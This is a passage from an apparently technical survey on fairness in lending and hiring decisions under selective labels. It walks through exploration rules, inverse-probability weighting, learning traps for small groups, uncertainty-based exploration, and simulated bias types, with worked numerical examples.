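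The test used 10,000 applicants for each starting cutoff and a million to evaluate the final rule. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to rules that were close to useless for profit, however much data the bank collected, because a curve fitted to high scores was inaccurate for lower ones. These rules still achieved demographic parity, so a bank that monitored only the selection-rate gap would not have noticed the problem. With more lenient starting cutoffs, the bank could get close to the highest possible profit, with a smaller gap than under the most profitable rule.

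### Giving everyone some chance of approval

As a remedy, Kilbertus and colleagues propose an exploring rule, which gives every type of applicant a chance of approval above zero. The simplest version approves everyone with probability one half, so the records match the population, but in the running example it would earn 5.0 a quarter, compared with 21.2 for the best rule. Much smaller chances of approval are enough in principle, and the selection need not be random, since the bank could approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise reject.

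They study two rules of this kind, both based on a weighted sum of the applicant's features, s. The logistic rule approves with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 88% when s is 2, 50% when s is 0 and about 5% when s is −3. Logistic regression uses the same curve to estimate the chance of repayment, but here it sets the chance of getting a loan.

The logistic rule rejects 12% of applicants with a score of 2, which loses profit and gives those applicants grounds for complaint. The semi-logistic rule avoids this by approving everyone with a score of zero or more and using the logistic curve only below zero. Both rules give every applicant some chance of approval, although for very low scores that chance may be too small to matter in practice.

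### Inverse-probability weighting

An exploring rule still produces lopsided records. Suppose the bank gives B's middle band a 10% chance of approval. About 3 of the 30 applicants get loans each quarter, so the band is too rare in the data by a factor of ten. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each borrower 1/π₀ times, where π₀ is the chance of approval that the borrower had. Each of the three borrowers then stands for ten applicants. To estimate the utility of a new rule π from loans made under the old one, the bank computes

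(1/n) × sum over borrowers of [π(x, z) / π₀(x, z)] × (y − c),

where n counts all applicants, including those it rejected, and y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the best value of the weighted objective equals the best value on the whole population, which a bank with a hard cutoff cannot guarantee.

The weights make the estimate right on average, but they also make it more sensitive to chance. After ten quarters, the bank would have about 30 loans from the band, and their average profit would have a standard error of about 0.11. The true average is 0.05, so the bank could not yet tell whether the band is profitable.

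The learning algorithm uses the same weights to adjust the rule:

1. The bank applies its current rule for one round and records the features and outcomes of the people it approves.
2. The algorithm draws a small batch of these records and, for each one, draws a trial decision from the rule it is adjusting. No one gets or loses a loan at this stage.
3. For each trial approval, it divides the profit on the loan by the old chance of approval. It multiplies the result by the gradient of log π, which is the direction in which the rule's parameters must move to make that approval more likely.
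4. It averages these products, moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction and repeats with new batches.
5. The bank uses the adjusted rule in the next round.

The logarithm appears because the rule makes random decisions. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, so averaging profit times the derivative of log π over decisions drawn from the rule gives the slope of expected profit.

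With the running example's payoffs, a repaid loan to someone who had a 10% chance of approval gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a default gets −1/0.1 = −10. If 75% of such people repay, the average is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5, and the algorithm makes approval more likely. If only 65% repay, the average is −0.9, and the algorithm makes approval less likely. The parity penalty also pushes the approval rate down for the group that is ahead and up for the other group.

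The bank may still need a lot of data from a poor first rule, and the estimates get very noisy if the new rule often approves people whom the old rule rarely approved. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore change the rule gradually over many rounds, using data from either the latest round or all rounds so far.

### What the experiments found

Kilbertus and colleagues compared these rules with a threshold rule that the simulated decision-maker retrained on the outcomes of its own approvals. Each run had 200 rounds, and they plotted medians over 30 runs. They measured the profit the current rule would earn on a fresh sample of applicants, and "effective utility", the average profit per applicant so far, which reflects any profit lost to exploring.

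Two of the three experiments used artificial data. Each applicant had one score, the two groups had different average scores, and the rules did not use group membership.

In one of these, with 32,768 applicants a round, the chance of repayment rose steadily with the score, and the best cutoff was −0.3. The exploring rules found this cutoff, but the threshold rule got stuck at a worse one because its model fitted the high scores well and never received data from the low ones. The threshold rule also had a wider selection-rate gap than the best rule, while the exploring rules' gaps were about the same as the best rule's or smaller.

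In the other experiment, with 4,096 applicants a round, approval was profitable in two separate ranges of scores, with an unprofitable stretch between them. The threshold rule settled on a cutoff of about 5 and missed the lower range because it never got data from scores below about 4. The exploring rules found the best single cutoff, which includes the lower range but also the unprofitable stretch above it. Here the higher profit came with a wider parity gap, so better learning does not always help parity. A large enough λ removed the gap in both experiments but reduced profit.

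The third experiment used records of people whom courts in Broward County, Florida, screened in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The decision was whether to release someone, and the groups were white and non-white. The starting model came from 500 randomly chosen cases. Each round drew 4,096 people from the same file, with replacement.

The threshold rule had a slight early advantage, but the exploring rules soon overtook it. After round 100, they were all ahead in effective utility as well, though 100 rounds would take 25 years for a bank that updates its rule once a quarter. The exploring rules also had smaller selection-rate gaps throughout, without any fairness penalty.

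This is encouraging but not very strong evidence for exploration. In 50 runs of a similar experiment in an earlier version of the paper, the threshold rule kept a small lead in effective utility over one of the logistic rules. That lead was not statistically significant, but the logistic rule's gap was significantly smaller. The paper acknowledges that the COMPAS records probably have selective labels too, so they can't fully represent the population. The paper also codes rearrest as y = 1, which in its profit formula would reward releasing people who are later rearrested, so the experiment presumably used the reverse coding.

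Later work suggests that a lender can do better by also learning from the applications it rejects, which it has on file but without outcomes. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports that, on several real datasets, a method using such unlabelled data accumulated more profit and had a smaller demographic-parity gap after 200 rounds than the methods it was compared with. It even earned more profit than a method with no fairness aim.

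The best rule for a bank that discounts future profit may still involve giving up on some applicants. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a single type of applicant with an unknown chance of repayment. With discounting, the best rule is deterministic. The bank approves everyone as long as the expected value of continuing, including the value of what it would learn, is positive, and then it stops for good. At first it accepts estimates somewhat below break-even, and it becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. If the bank instead maximises its long-run average profit without discounting, the chance of approval never falls to zero. A discounting bank that starts with an unlucky run of defaults may therefore have good reason to stop lending to a profitable group, and it will then see no further outcomes that could correct its estimate.

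### Why a smaller group is more likely to get trapped

Such bad luck is more common with small samples. Suppose a bank estimates a band's chance of repayment from its past loans, and the true chance is 0.75. The estimate falls below the break-even point of 0.714 about 38% of the time with 20 past loans, about 21% with 100, and about 5% with 400. A bank has fewer past loans from a smaller group, so it is more likely to start with an error that lasts.

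Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, identify another disadvantage of small groups, which comes from competition. They model hiring as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a decision-maker learns only about the options it chooses. Each firm in turn hires one worker from a new set of candidates. It sees every candidate's characteristics but learns a worker's skill only after hiring them. All firms share their data and hire whoever has the highest predicted skill. None is prejudiced, and the groups are equally skilled.

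The firms do not know that the groups are alike, so they fit a separate model to each. Komiyama and Noda justify this on the grounds that an exam score or a recommendation letter may mean different things for different groups. The trap depends on separate models, because in a pooled model data on the majority would correct errors about the minority. American lenders are not allowed to fit separate models by race or sex, so for them a trap like this would have to arise through some other feature that differs between groups, such as neighbourhood.

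If an unlucky early sample leads firms to underestimate the minority, the error tends to disappear when each firm sees one candidate from each group. The majority candidate is below average half the time, and in some of those rounds the firm hires the minority candidate despite the low estimate, which gives firms new data. Komiyama and Noda prove that the total skill lost, compared with always hiring the best candidate, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

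With ten majority candidates for every minority candidate, the chance that all ten are below average is 1 in 1,024, or about once in 1,000 hires, so the best majority candidate nearly always beats an underestimated minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda use the term perpetual underestimation for the case where firms hire nobody from the minority after the initial sample. They prove that its probability stays substantial if the number of majority candidates in each round exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires, which is about 10 for 1,000 hires and 20 for a million. The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of hires.

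They also ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hires each, with two minority candidates a round and 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the two groups were equal in number and became more common as the majority grew. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) groups this model with other "learning traps", in which society never finds out how good a disfavoured group is.

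The competition effect applies to lending only if money is limited. If the bank can fund every profitable loan, applicants from a large majority group don't take loans away from others, but an underestimated group also doesn't gain approvals when the other applicants are weak. In the running example, the bank keeps rejecting B's middle band even though the two groups are the same size.

Among several remedies, Komiyama and Noda test a government subsidy based on an upper confidence bound, the highest skill plausible for a candidate given the data. The subsidy equals the difference between this bound and the firm's estimate, so it is large for groups that firms know little about. It prevents perpetual underestimation, but the payments never end because some uncertainty always remains. A hybrid version stops paying once the uncertainty falls below a set level, when ordinary variation among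 candidates is enough to keep the firms learning. Its total cost barely grows with the number of hires. In the simulations, it needed a much smaller budget than the permanent subsidy, and the firms also lost less skill.

They also study the Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns more about each. If interviews are informative enough, minority finalists are sometimes hired despite the low estimates, and the firms gather data. But when the two best candidates both come from the majority, the firm can't interview both, and this drawback remains after the estimates have become accurate. In the simulations, the permanent rule lost more skill than no intervention. Dropping it after 100 of the 1,000 hires reduced the loss and made hiring fairer.

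## How do lending rules that take account of uncertainty choose whom to approve?

A bank that has underestimated a group can find out only by lending to some people it would otherwise reject, and it has to decide which ones. Lee and colleagues compare five rules for choosing them. None of the rules has a target for group approval rates, so any change in the selection-rate gap is a by-product.

In their simulation, the bank can make a limited number of loans each quarter, equal to 80% of the number of applicants who would repay, which can be known only in a simulation. It reserves most of the loans for applicants it is confident about and uses 2% to 10% of each quarter's loans for exploration. The exploratory loans go only to uncertain applicants, who fall between a clear rejection and a clear approval. To get any loan, an applicant needs an estimated repayment chance of at least 10%. This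 minimum is very low, since a loan with a 10% chance of repayment loses 0.86 on average in the running example.

| Rule | What the bank needs | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | An estimated chance of repayment for each applicant | Approves those above a cutoff and never explores |
| Random exploration | The estimates and an uncertain band | Lends to a random few in the band and applies the cutoff to everyone else |
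| Probability-weighted exploration | The same | Draws from the band, favouring applicants with higher estimates |
| Uncertainty-aware exploration | The same, plus a confidence interval for each estimate | Draws at random from applicants whose interval contains the cutoff |
| Counterfactual utility | The estimates, the payoffs and a loan budget | Trains the model with an extra term for rejected applicants, then applies a cutoff that fits the budget |

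The output in each case is a list of approvals.

### Two applicants with the same estimate

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values around an estimate. Lee and colleagues use p ± Δ, where p is the applicant's estimated chance of repayment and

Δ = 1.96 × √(∇pᵀ (XᵀWX)⁻¹ ∇p).

X is the table of past borrowers' features, one row per borrower. W is a diagonal matrix containing p(1 − p) for each borrower, and the inverted matrix in the middle measures how uncertain the model's weights are given the past data. The vector ∇p, which equals p(1 − p) times the applicant's features, measures how much the applicant's estimate changes when the weights change. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval.

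If the model estimates each band of applicants separately, the formula simplifies to 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of past loans in the band.

In the earlier example, the bank estimates group B's middle band to have a repayment probability of 0.65, when the truth is 0.75. If that estimate comes from 60 past loans, an applicant from this band has an interval from 0.53 to 0.77. An applicant from group A has the same estimate, but it comes from 1,000 loans, so the interval runs only from 0.62 to 0.68. By the bank's estimates, either loan would lose 0.09 on average, but only the group B applicant's interval contains the break-even probability of 0.714.

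The bank rejects 100 of its 200 applicants, 20 from A and 80 from B. Suppose it adds ten exploratory loans, and B's lowest band also has only 60 past loans.

| Rule | Chance of a loan, applicant from A | Chance of a loan, applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 |
| Random exploration | 10% | 10% |
| Probability-weighted exploration | about 10.6% | about 10.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware exploration | 0 | 12.5% |
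| Counterfactual utility | 0, unless training lifts the estimate above the cutoff | 0, unless training lifts the estimate above the cutoff |

Weighting by probability hardly matters here because the 100 estimates are all 0.6 or 0.65. If the band reached down to 0.1, an applicant at 0.65 would be 6.5 times as likely to get a loan as one at 0.1.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version with no lottery, in which the bank approves anyone for whom p + Δ is above the cutoff. The applicant from B would then get a loan, and the one from A would not. They argue that this differs from affirmative action because the extra chance comes from how little the bank knows about an applicant, not from the applicant's group. An unusual applicant from A would benefit in the same way. Still, an American bank that used race or sex to calculate its intervals would probably run into the ban on disparate treatment.

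### How exploration changes the gap

The naive rule can change the gap only through new outcomes, and in this example the gap stays at 60 points. Exploration changes the gap immediately, because more of the rejected applicants are in group B. Of ten random loans, about eight go to B and two to A, and the gap falls to 54. Probability weighting gives nearly the same result. With the interval rule, all ten loans go to B and the gap falls to 50.

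If the bank's budget is fixed, those ten loans have to replace others. The least promising applicants it currently approves are in A's middle band, so A's approval rate would fall by another ten points and profit would fall by 0.5.

Exploration can also change the gap later by correcting the estimates, and the interval rule does this faster. B's middle band needs about 108 new loans, repaid at the true rate of 75%, before its estimate reaches break-even. Random exploration supplies three a quarter, so this takes 36 quarters, or nine years. Under the interval rule, B's lowest band stops receiving exploratory loans after about two quarters, because a dozen more loans narrow its interval enough to exclude 0.714. All ten exploratory loans each quarter then go to the middle band, and its estimate reaches break-even after about 12 quarters.

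Before exploring, the bank has only its own 60 loans to go on, and they imply about a 15% chance that the middle band is profitable. A hundred exploratory loans would cost an expected 9 units. Even if they revealed the band's true repayment rate exactly, the expected benefit would be about 0.2 units a quarter, so the bank would need about 45 quarters to recover the cost. The interval rule does well in this example because the estimate happens to be too low. A bank that cares only about profit and discounts the future might reasonably explore less. The discount rate affects how lenient Wei's optimal rule is, but it plays no part in a 95% interval.

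The interval also covers only the uncertainty that comes from having few loans. A curve fitted to thousands of high scores may give narrow intervals for low scores even where it is badly wrong, as in the credit-score test, and the bank would then see no reason to explore.

The best evidence that an interval rule can shift group shares without a quota comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used a large American company's records to compare two algorithms for choosing which applicants to interview. Both started from the same model, trained on applications from 2016–2017, and learned from their own selections in 2018 and 2019. One ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other, an upper-confidence-bound rule, added to that estimate a bonus of 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant was relative to the training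 data.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with an uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters, so this company could have had more diversity and more successful interviews. But the hiring rate was five percentage points lower with the exploration bonus than without it. Black, Hispanic and female applicants still made up larger shares of those selected than under the recruiters when race, ethnicity and gender were removed from the models. The bonus rule also selected better candidates than a conventional model with group quotas.

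The hiring rates depend on reweighting the outcomes of people the recruiters interviewed, and the algorithms could learn only from those people. A bad interview also costs much less than a defaulted loan, so the same exploration might cost a lender more.

### A utility function with a cutoff of one half

Behind the counterfactual rule is Lee and colleagues' argument that utility should also count rejected applicants. They define it as

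d × (y·g − (1 − y)·l) + (1 − d) × ((1 − y)·g − y·l).

The term they add to realised profit credits the bank with g for a rejected defaulter and charges it l for a rejected repayer.

The paper does not work out the cutoff that this implies, but it takes only a comparison of the two choices. For an applicant whose chance of repayment is p, approval is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l on average, and rejection is worth (1 − p)·g − p·l. Approval is at least as good when

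p·(g + l) ≥ (1 − p)·(g + l),

which means p ≥ 1/2. The payoffs have dropped out. A bank with this utility lends to anyone who is more likely than not to repay, even if a default costs 20 times what a repaid loan earns. This agrees with the break-even probability only when g and l are equal.

In the running example, approving an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would lose the bank 0.16 on average, but rejecting the same applicant scores −0.44, so the bank approves. With the three bands from earlier and correct estimates, it would approve all 200 applicants. The selection-rate gap would be zero, but profit would fall by 53%, from 21.2 to 10.0. Levelling up, the expensive way to reach parity in that example, reduced profit by 23%.

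The paper may have swapped g and l by mistake in the term for rejected applicants. A bank that rejects someone who would have repaid forgoes a gain of g, and a bank that rejects someone who would have defaulted avoids a loss of l. The paper's table fits this reading, since it calls these cases an "unrealized gain" and an "unrealized loss". Switching the two letters back restores the cutoff of l/(g + l), or 0.714.

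Even the swapped version counts some money twice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that a refused loan must have the same value whether or not the applicant would have repaid, since the bank's cash flow is the same. Comparing refusal with lending already accounts for the forgone profit, so charging for it again mixes two baselines. Elkan's example was a widely used German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 5 to approving a defaulter, 1 to rejecting a repayer and 0 otherwise. If one bank has one customer of each of the four types (approved or refused, repayer or defaulter) and another has four approved customers who all repay, the real difference between the banks is 8, but the dataset's costs give 6. Those costs still produce the right cutoff, a repayment probability of 5/6, whereas the utility in Lee and colleagues' formula does not.

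A lender could have other reasons to lend below break-even, such as wanting to count the harm to a creditworthy person who is refused. If it values that harm at h, its cutoff becomes l/(g + l + h), and in the running example an h of 0.6 lowers the cutoff to one half. But h would then be the lender's judgement about the harm, which it could defend or change. With the printed utility, the implied h is always l − g. If the loss on a default doubled to 2, the implied harm of refusing a creditworthy applicant would rise from 0.6 to 1.6, although nothing had changed for the applicant.

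### What the training objective rewards

Lee and colleagues do not train the model on this utility. They turn the decision into a smooth function of the estimate, D = 1/(1 + e^(−α(p − τ))), where τ is the cutoff and α controls how sharply approval switches on. The model is then trained to maximise the sum over applicants of

D × (Y·g − (1 − Y)·l) + (1 − D) × (p·g − (1 − p)·l).

Y is the applicant's outcome. The second half differs from that of the stated utility because it adds, for each rejected applicant, the profit the bank predicts it would have made by lending.

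Collecting terms, which the paper does not do, gives a simpler expression:

(g + l) × [D·Y + (1 − D)·p] − l.

The objective counts actual repayments among approved applicants and the model's own predictions among rejected ones. The payoffs only rescale the total. If the estimates are right, an applicant contributes the same amount on average whether the bank approves or rejects them, so the objective favors neither decision, though it does favor raising p.

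The derivative with respect to p shows how strong that reason is. Write D′ for the rate at which D rises with p, which equals α·D·(1 − D). The product rule gives

(g + l) × [D′·(Y − p) + (1 − D)].

The part with Y − p responds to evidence. It is positive after a repayment, negative after a default, and zero on average when the estimate is right. The other part, 1 − D, is always positive and is largest for the applicants the bank is most likely to reject.

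For an applicant with an estimate of 0.4, a cutoff of 0.714 and an α of 20, D is about 0.002 and D′ is about 0.04. The paper gives no value for α, so 20 is only illustrative. The derivative is 1.43 if the record shows that the applicant repaid and 1.38 if it shows a default, so the estimate goes up by nearly the same amount either way.

Outcomes matter more when the estimate is closer to the cutoff. At an estimate of 0.65, a repayment produces an update of 2.76 and a default produces one of −1.99. If 65% of such applicants repay, the average update is 1.10, so the model raises an estimate that was already correct. If the model can set this type's estimate freely, is given everyone's outcome and keeps the same cutoff, the estimate settles at about 0.73, where the evidence that it is too high balances the upward push. This estimate is above break-even, so the bank approves these applicants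 and loses an average of 0.09 per loan. Ordinary logistic regression would settle at the correct estimate of 0.65.

A real bank does not observe Y for the applicants it rejects, and the paper does not specify what value to use instead. The choice hardly matters for clear rejections, because D′ is close to zero. If the bank uses its own prediction p, Y − p is zero and the derivative is (g + l)(1 − D), which is positive for every rejected applicant. If it assumes they would all have defaulted, estimates near the cutoff can fall. The simulation code may also differ from the printed formula, so the exact size of the effect in the experiments is uncertain.

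### From higher estimates to a narrower gap

Raising everyone's estimate equally would not change any decisions in this simulation, because the bank resets τ each quarter to fit its budget. The gap changes only if some applicants move up the ranking, which is likely when one group has more rejections. With correct estimates, the running example has 50 rejected applicants in B and 20 in A, so estimates rise more for features that are more common in B. The effect is larger if the bank has few recorded outcomes for B, because there is less data to limit the increase.

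Suppose the bank can make 130 loans, and the push ranks 15 people from B's lowest band above 15 from A's middle band, so that both groups have an approval rate of 65%. Each swap replaces an expected gain of 0.05 with an expected loss of 0.16, so profit falls by 3.15, or 15%. The objective has no term that would stop the swaps at parity. Another 15 would raise B's approval rate to 80%, lower A's to 50%, and bring the total fall in profit to 30%.

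The same push could raise profit if the bank's records made B look worse than it is, because the inflated estimates would then be closer to the truth. The rule cannot distinguish the two situations. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, it was consistently the least profitable of the five rules, and whether it narrowed the gap depended on the kind of bias.

A bank can start out optimistic about applicants it would otherwise reject and become less so as defaults accumulate. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which the bank temporarily adds new applicants to its data as if they had repaid, retrains its model and lends to those the retrained model approves. An invented repayment can be enough to win approval when the bank has seen few outcomes among similar borrowers, but it makes little difference once many of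 them have defaulted.

The real outcome then replaces the invented one, so after enough defaults the model stops repeating mistaken approvals. In tests on three benchmark problems, the method was three to five times as likely to overrule the current model's rejection when approval was the right decision as when it was not. The method is not designed for fairness, but like the interval rule it favours people about whom the bank knows little. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, so a cutoff of one half is correct in their setting.

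### A rule that penalises the gap directly

Kilbertus and colleagues' squared penalty acts directly on approval rates, so unlike the counterfactual objective, it stops shifting them once the groups reach parity. The bank can also measure how much profit it gives up for parity by choosing the penalty's weight, λ, and comparing the resulting profit with what it would earn at λ = 0.

The penalty does not itself make the estimates more accurate. It leads to the same approvals whether or not B's low estimate is correct, although lending to more people in B may reveal whether it is. Interval-based exploration responds to missing information, so it decreases as repayment outcomes come in, and it may leave a large gap if the groups really repay at different rates. It can also work without recording anyone's group, whereas a bank that penalises the gap has to know or estimate each applicant's group.

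## How do the results change with the kind of bias in the data?

The effect of closing the approval gap on a lender's profit depends on whether group B really repays less often or only appears to in the records. A bank can rarely tell which is true from its own data, but a researcher can control this in a simulation. Lee and colleagues therefore tested their five rules on artificial applicants from Baumann and colleagues' generator, adding one kind of bias at a time and comparing the results.

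### How the generator builds an applicant

The generator first assigns each applicant to a group. Write Z = 1 for group B, which the biases harm, and Z = 0 for group A. Three more draws then fix the applicant's true circumstances:

R = N_R − h_R·Z

Q = a whole number from 0 to K, drawn from a binomial distribution with probability σ(h_Q·Z − α_RQ·R)

S = α_R·R − α_Q·Q − h_Y·Z + N_S

R stands for resources, such as salary. Its random part, N_R, follows a gamma distribution, which gives most people modest resources and a few people large ones. Q is a contextual feature, such as the part of the city where the applicant lives. σ is the logistic curve, so people with fewer resources tend to live in higher-numbered zones. S is an unobserved score that rises with resources, falls with the zone number and includes a normally distributed element of luck, N_S. The α's are weights. The applicant repays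 (Y = 1) if S is above a cutoff.

The three h parameters set the strength of historical bias. A positive h_R lowers group B's salaries, a positive h_Q puts its members in worse zones, and a positive h_Y lowers their ability to repay in ways that salary and zone don't capture.

The bank's records come from two further equations:

R′ = R − m_R·Z + noise

S′ = S − m_Y·Z + noise

The bank sees R′ instead of R, and its file records a repayment (Y′ = 1) if S′ is above the cutoff. The two m parameters set the strength of the measurement bias.

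Suppose an applicant from group B has resources of 5 before any bias, lives in zone 1 and has a luck value of 0.5. In this example, resources have a weight of 1, the zone has a weight of 2, and the cutoff is 3. We ignore the recording noise.

| Setting | True score | Repays? | Resources on file | Zone on file | Outcome on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 3.5 | yes | 5 | 1 | repaid |
| Historical, resources (h_R = 1) | 2.5 | no | 4 | 1 | default |
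| Historical, zone (h_Q = 1) | 1.5 | no | 5 | 2 | default |
| Historical, outcome (h_Y = 2) | 1.5 | no | 5 | 1 | default |
| Measurement, resources (m_R = 1) | 3.5 | yes | 4 | 1 | repaid |
| Measurement, outcome (m_Y = 2) | 3.5 | yes | 5 | 1 | default |
| Resources omitted | 3.5 | yes | missing | 1 | repaid |

The bias on zones makes a worse zone more likely but not certain, and the table assumes that this applicant got one. The generator creates under-representation by deleting members of group B. In the harsher version, it keeps those with the lowest resources, so this applicant might be deleted.

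Another setting, interaction proxy bias, has a misleading name. According to the documentation for Baumann and colleagues' *BiasOnDemand* code, it is a historical bias that lowers the outcomes of group B members with high resources. That could happen if, for example, well-paid people in B mostly had insecure jobs. In this setting the file is accurate, and the groups really do differ in repayment.

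The two outcome biases, measurement and historical, produce the same record for this applicant: resources of 5, zone 1 and a default. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which reuses the generator, notes that the biases are mathematically equivalent and merges them into one parameter. Yet a loan to her earns 0.4 under measurement bias and loses 1 under historical bias. A rule that uses only the recorded data cannot treat her differently in the two cases.

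### When parity recovers lost profit

Suppose the bank's estimates for group A are as before, with 50 people at 0.9, 30 at 0.75 and 20 at 0.6. For group B, it estimates 50 people at 0.75, 30 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.45. Either these estimates are right, or the clerks' errors have lowered every estimate for B by 0.15 and the two groups are really alike.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit if the records are right | Profit if they understate B |
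|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80% | 50% | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| Levelling down | 50% | 50% | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Levelling up | 80% | 80% | 12.2 | 29.0 |

If the records understate B, levelling up gives the highest profit any rule could earn. But a bank that must equalise approval rates and uses its own records to find the cheapest way will level down, which costs it 1.5 in both cases. A parity requirement can therefore correct for biased records, but a profit-seeking bank may well meet it by levelling down, which does not correct for them. If the records are right, parity costs money whether the bank levels up or down, and equal approval rates do not change anyone's ability to repay.

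The bank might find the error in its accounts. If clerks mark late repayments as defaults, the bank still receives the money, so the 50 loans to group B bring in 13.0, while the recorded outcomes imply 2.5. This check fails if the bank acts on the false defaults, for instance by selling the debt at a loss.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, criticise researchers who cite biased outcomes as a reason to build fair models but then judge those models against the same outcomes. Using the table, such a researcher would compare 17.0 with 12.2 and report a large trade-off, although the true figures might be 27.5 and 29.0. Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias in their data and found that fairness can often improve accuracy when the evaluation accounts for that bias.

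Their preferred method also learns from records without outcomes. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, objected that the method assumes these records are fair. For a lender, these records would be rejected applications, and if payslips understate the resources of people in B, they do so on rejected applications too. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments, notes that all the other fairness-aware models did badly when the sample was skewed. It also finds that reweighing, which changes how much each record counts in training, dealt with skewed samples but not with biased outcomes.

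Baumann and colleagues ran a similar test on lending data from their generator, with a single round of decisions and everyone's outcome recorded. When the recorded outcomes were biased against women, requiring equal approval rates completely removed the effect of the bias, as measured by true repayment. Leaving gender out of the model worked about as well, because the features were unbiased. When women actually repaid less often, requiring equal approval rates reduced accuracy, and the loss grew with the bias. The complete correction depends on the bias lowering every woman's score by the same amount, so that women are still ranked correctly among themselves and only the threshold is wrong.

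Equal opportunity did not work in that test because the algorithm equalised approval rates among people recorded as repayers, so the model looked fair when it was not. Yet Blum and Stangl, in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), proved that enforcing equal opportunity on very biased records can recover the most accurate rule for the true data. They assumed that the disadvantaged group is under-represented and that some of its good outcomes are recorded as bad ones.

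The two findings differ because the errors fall on different people. Suppose the groups are truly alike, and the bank approves the top two bands in A but only the top band in B, so that it approves 85% of A's repayers and 57% of B's. Clerks then wrongly record a third of B's repayers as defaulters. If the errors are random, the remaining repayers are a fair sample, and the approval rate among B's recorded repayers is still 57%. If all the errors are in the lower two bands, that rate rises to 85%, and equal opportunity appears to hold. Blum and Stangl assume random errors. Baumann and colleagues' generator subtracts a constant from the score, so the errors fall mostly on people who were just above the cutoff. Late payers are probably closer to the second pattern, since people with little money to spare are more likely to pay late.

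The theorem also requires the true best rule to be fair. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule available already satisfies equal opportunity and meets a robustness condition. When groups really do repay at different rates, the most accurate rule will often not satisfy equal opportunity. In the original three-band example, the most profitable rule approves a much larger share of A's repayers than of B's, so equalizing the shares would move the bank away from that rule.

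Biased features need a different remedy. Baumann and colleagues use the example of a college whose admission test understates the ability of one group. A model that is given each applicant's group can add back the missing points and lose little accuracy. Without this information, the model can't make the correction, so it is less accurate and creates gaps on every fairness measure in the study. American lenders face this problem because they may not use race or sex in their models.

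### How the five rules did

Lee and colleagues generated 20,000 applicants for each run and split them into quarters. They gave each of six biases three possible strengths, including zero.

| Bias | Strengths tested |
|---|---|
| Historical, outcome | 0, 2, 4 |
| Measurement, outcome | 0, 2, 4 |
| Historical, resources | 0, 1, 4 |
| Historical, zone | 0, 1, 4 |
| Measurement, resources (biased proxy) | 0, 1, 2 |
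| Interaction proxy bias | 0, 2, 4 |

These are large biases. Luck has a standard deviation of 2 points in the score, so an applicant whose features put her 2 points above the cutoff has an 84% chance of repaying. If the cutoff stays fixed, a historical outcome bias of 2 reduces that chance to 50%, and a bias of 4 to 16%.

The researchers also varied the share of the loan budget reserved for confident approvals (60%, 70% or 80%) and the share used for exploration, and they used five random seeds. For the main rankings, they reserved 70% of the budget for confident approvals and used 5% for exploration, introduced one bias at a time, and averaged the results over the seeds.

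The results include a false-positive gap and a false-negative gap as well as the selection-rate gap. The false-positive gap compares the share of would-be defaulters in each group who get loans. The false-negative gap compares the share of would-be repayers in each group who are refused, so it is the equal-opportunity gap with the sign reversed. Both gaps use applicants' true outcomes.

| Setting | Selection-rate gap at the end | False-positive gap at the end |
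|---|---|---|
| No bias | Similar under all five rules | Similar under all five rules |
| Outcome bias, historical or measurement | Close to zero under the counterfactual rule | Smaller under the counterfactual rule |
| Biased proxy for resources | Widest under the counterfactual rule | Smallest under probability-weighted exploration |
| Interaction proxy bias | Large under every rule | Large under every rule |

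The false-negative gap was the least stable. Rules that approved more people from the disadvantaged group sometimes narrowed the gap at first and then overshot. Under the interaction bias, the gap kept growing. No rule prevented very large gaps in the worst cases, and the counterfactual rule's results varied most.

Probability-weighted exploration was the most profitable rule in nearly every setting, and the counterfactual rule was the least profitable. If every rule spends its whole budget, the rules rank by how many repayers they picked. With n loans and a share r of them repaid, profit in the running example is n × (1.4·r − 1), which rises with r. The paper doesn't give the loss on default, but a different loss would change only the size of the differences between rules, not their order.

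The differences in profit may not be large. In the main text's chart for outcome measurement bias, profits range from 6 to 7 in the paper's normalised units, so the worst result is at most about 14% below the best.

When the researchers pooled all 729 combinations of bias strengths, both probability-weighted and uncertainty-aware exploration had smaller and more consistent selection-rate gaps than the naive rule. This is better evidence for exploration than any single setting, but it mostly describes data with several biases at once. Only 12 of the combinations have exactly one bias, and the average combination has four.

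### Why each bias favours different rules

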